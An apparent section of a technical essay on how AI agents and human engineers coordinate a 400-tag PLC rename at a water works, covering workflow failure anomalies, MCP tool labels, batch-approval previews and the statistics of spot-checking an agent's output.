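The 400 renames in the PLC project also have to reach the reporting database and the firm that maintains the control-room display. If only some of these updates succeed, the plant's systems will use different names for the same items.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) illustrates this with a trip on a budget of €1,500. An agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, and both bookings go through. The total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight isn't refundable, so the traveller has paid €900 and has no trip.

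They describe eight such anomalies. The examples here apply them to the water works:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The server gets no reply, sends the name list again, and the display firm does the job twice |
| Missing effect | The server gets no reply, assumes that the display has the new names, and completes the batch |
| Orphaned compensation | The server gets no reply and sends an order to restore the old names, without knowing whether the display ever changed |
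| Residue | The server rolls back the renames, but the display keeps the new names |
| Premature effect | The display firm receives the names before the engineer has approved them, and she rejects the batch |
| Contaminated work | Another agent writes a report using names from a batch that the server then rolls back |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish different name lists, both based on the same old one |
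| Phantom compensation | The owner withdraws the list, but the display firm has already printed new operating manuals |

The first three all start with a missing reply. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no procedure on the agent's side can solve this in general. If the agent can't find out whether the update happened, then repeating it, assuming success, reversing it and giving up are all risky. The display's software has to either recognise a repeated request or report the request's status when asked.

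The server can prevent some of the other anomalies by holding back the name list until the engineer has approved the batch. A preview of the display's changes also helps, because the server can then test the combined result before anything is final. But withdrawing the list can't correct manuals that the display firm has already printed.

Their last limit is the most awkward for a plant. Several irreversible changes in different systems can't take effect together unless the systems support it. Each system must first guarantee that it can make its change, then make it on a shared signal. Few control-room displays are likely to offer this. The engineer's best option is probably to plan a stop, load the PLC program and the display's new configuration together, and test both before restarting the plant.

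MCP's optional labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no way to specify an idempotency key, a status query or an undo operation. Trofimov and Novikov counted the labels on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry and found that 74.0% had at least one. A single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools, and 52.8% of the remaining tools had a label. The census left out 9,454 servers with no remote address, which probably include most servers for engineering software. A server for TIA Portal can still offer keys and status queries, but its developer has to explain them to agents in the tool descriptions.

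The eight anomalies are a way to think through a design, but Trofimov and Novikov don't report how often any of them happens. They also leave formal proofs of the limits to later work.

### Approving the batch as a whole

One approval for 400 renames takes a few minutes instead of two hours, but only if the preview is short enough to read. Webflow, which makes software for building websites, already handles bulk edits in this way. Its skill for updating many pages validates the changes, shows a preview and asks for confirmation before it applies them. For the 400 tags, the engineer could see this:

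```
Batch bt-0217: 400 renames, 2,800 uses in the program

LOOK AT THESE FIRST (9)
  5  an operator screen reads the tag under its old name
  3  the wiring list gives a different valve
  1  an alarm text contains the old name

ROUTINE (391)
  236  V101_OPN style      ->  A2_V101_OpenCmd style
  155  VLV_207_Open style  ->  A3_V207_OpenCmd style

NOT CHECKED: reporting database, second controller
```

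The groups separate changes that look the same but have different effects. Claude Skills' *Spec Kitty Bulk Edit Classification*, a set of instructions for programming agents, requires the agent to sort the places where a name occurs before it renames anything. The same word may be a variable in one place and a file name or a message that users read in another. In a PLC project, the server can safely update a name in the program, but changing an alarm text is riskier because operators may know the alarm by its old wording.

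The remaining 391 renames are routine and have passed every automatic check. Suppose the agent had a 1% chance, independently for each of the 400 tags, of choosing a valid but wrong name. The expected number of wrong names is four, and the chance that there are none is again about 2%. An engineer who approves the batch should therefore assume that it contains mistakes, even if the agent is right 99% of the time.

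She could check a random sample. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes. If she finds no mistakes, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the error rate, at 95% confidence, of 3 divided by the sample size:

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

The rule works because a batch with 5% wrong names would produce a clean sample of 60 only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%). So after checking for 20 minutes without finding a mistake, she still can't rule out about 20 wrong names among the 400. The exact limit is slightly lower, about 18, because the sample is 15% of the batch.

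The sample is even worse at finding rare mistakes. If four of the 400 names are wrong, a random sample of 60 misses all four 52% of the time. She would need to check about 210 names to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and she would still have to find the other mistakes.

Real mistakes are probably correlated. An agent that has misread one contractor's numbering may get dozens of names wrong in the same way, which makes sampling more useful. Checking 30 names from each naming style is better than checking 60 from the whole list. If a tenth of the names in one style are wrong, a sample of 30 from that style will include at least one wrong name about 96% of the time.

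The engineer can therefore use a sample to judge whether the rule behind the new names is sound, but not whether every name is correct. To check every name, the server has to compare all 400 with the wiring list, which a computer can do almost instantly. Her sample is then most useful for checking what the comparison can't cover, such as whether the wiring list matches the cables on site.

Whether to approve the batch also depends on how much harm a remaining mistake could do. Four wrong names are tolerable if the server can reverse them exactly and nobody has yet loaded the project onto the controller. The 12 deletions are few enough for her to check individually, so they don't belong in a batch she approves from a sample.

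She should also be able to strike out single rows without rejecting everything. If she removes the three renames that contradict the wiring list, the server has to run the trial again, because one of those tags may now keep a name that another tag is due to be given.
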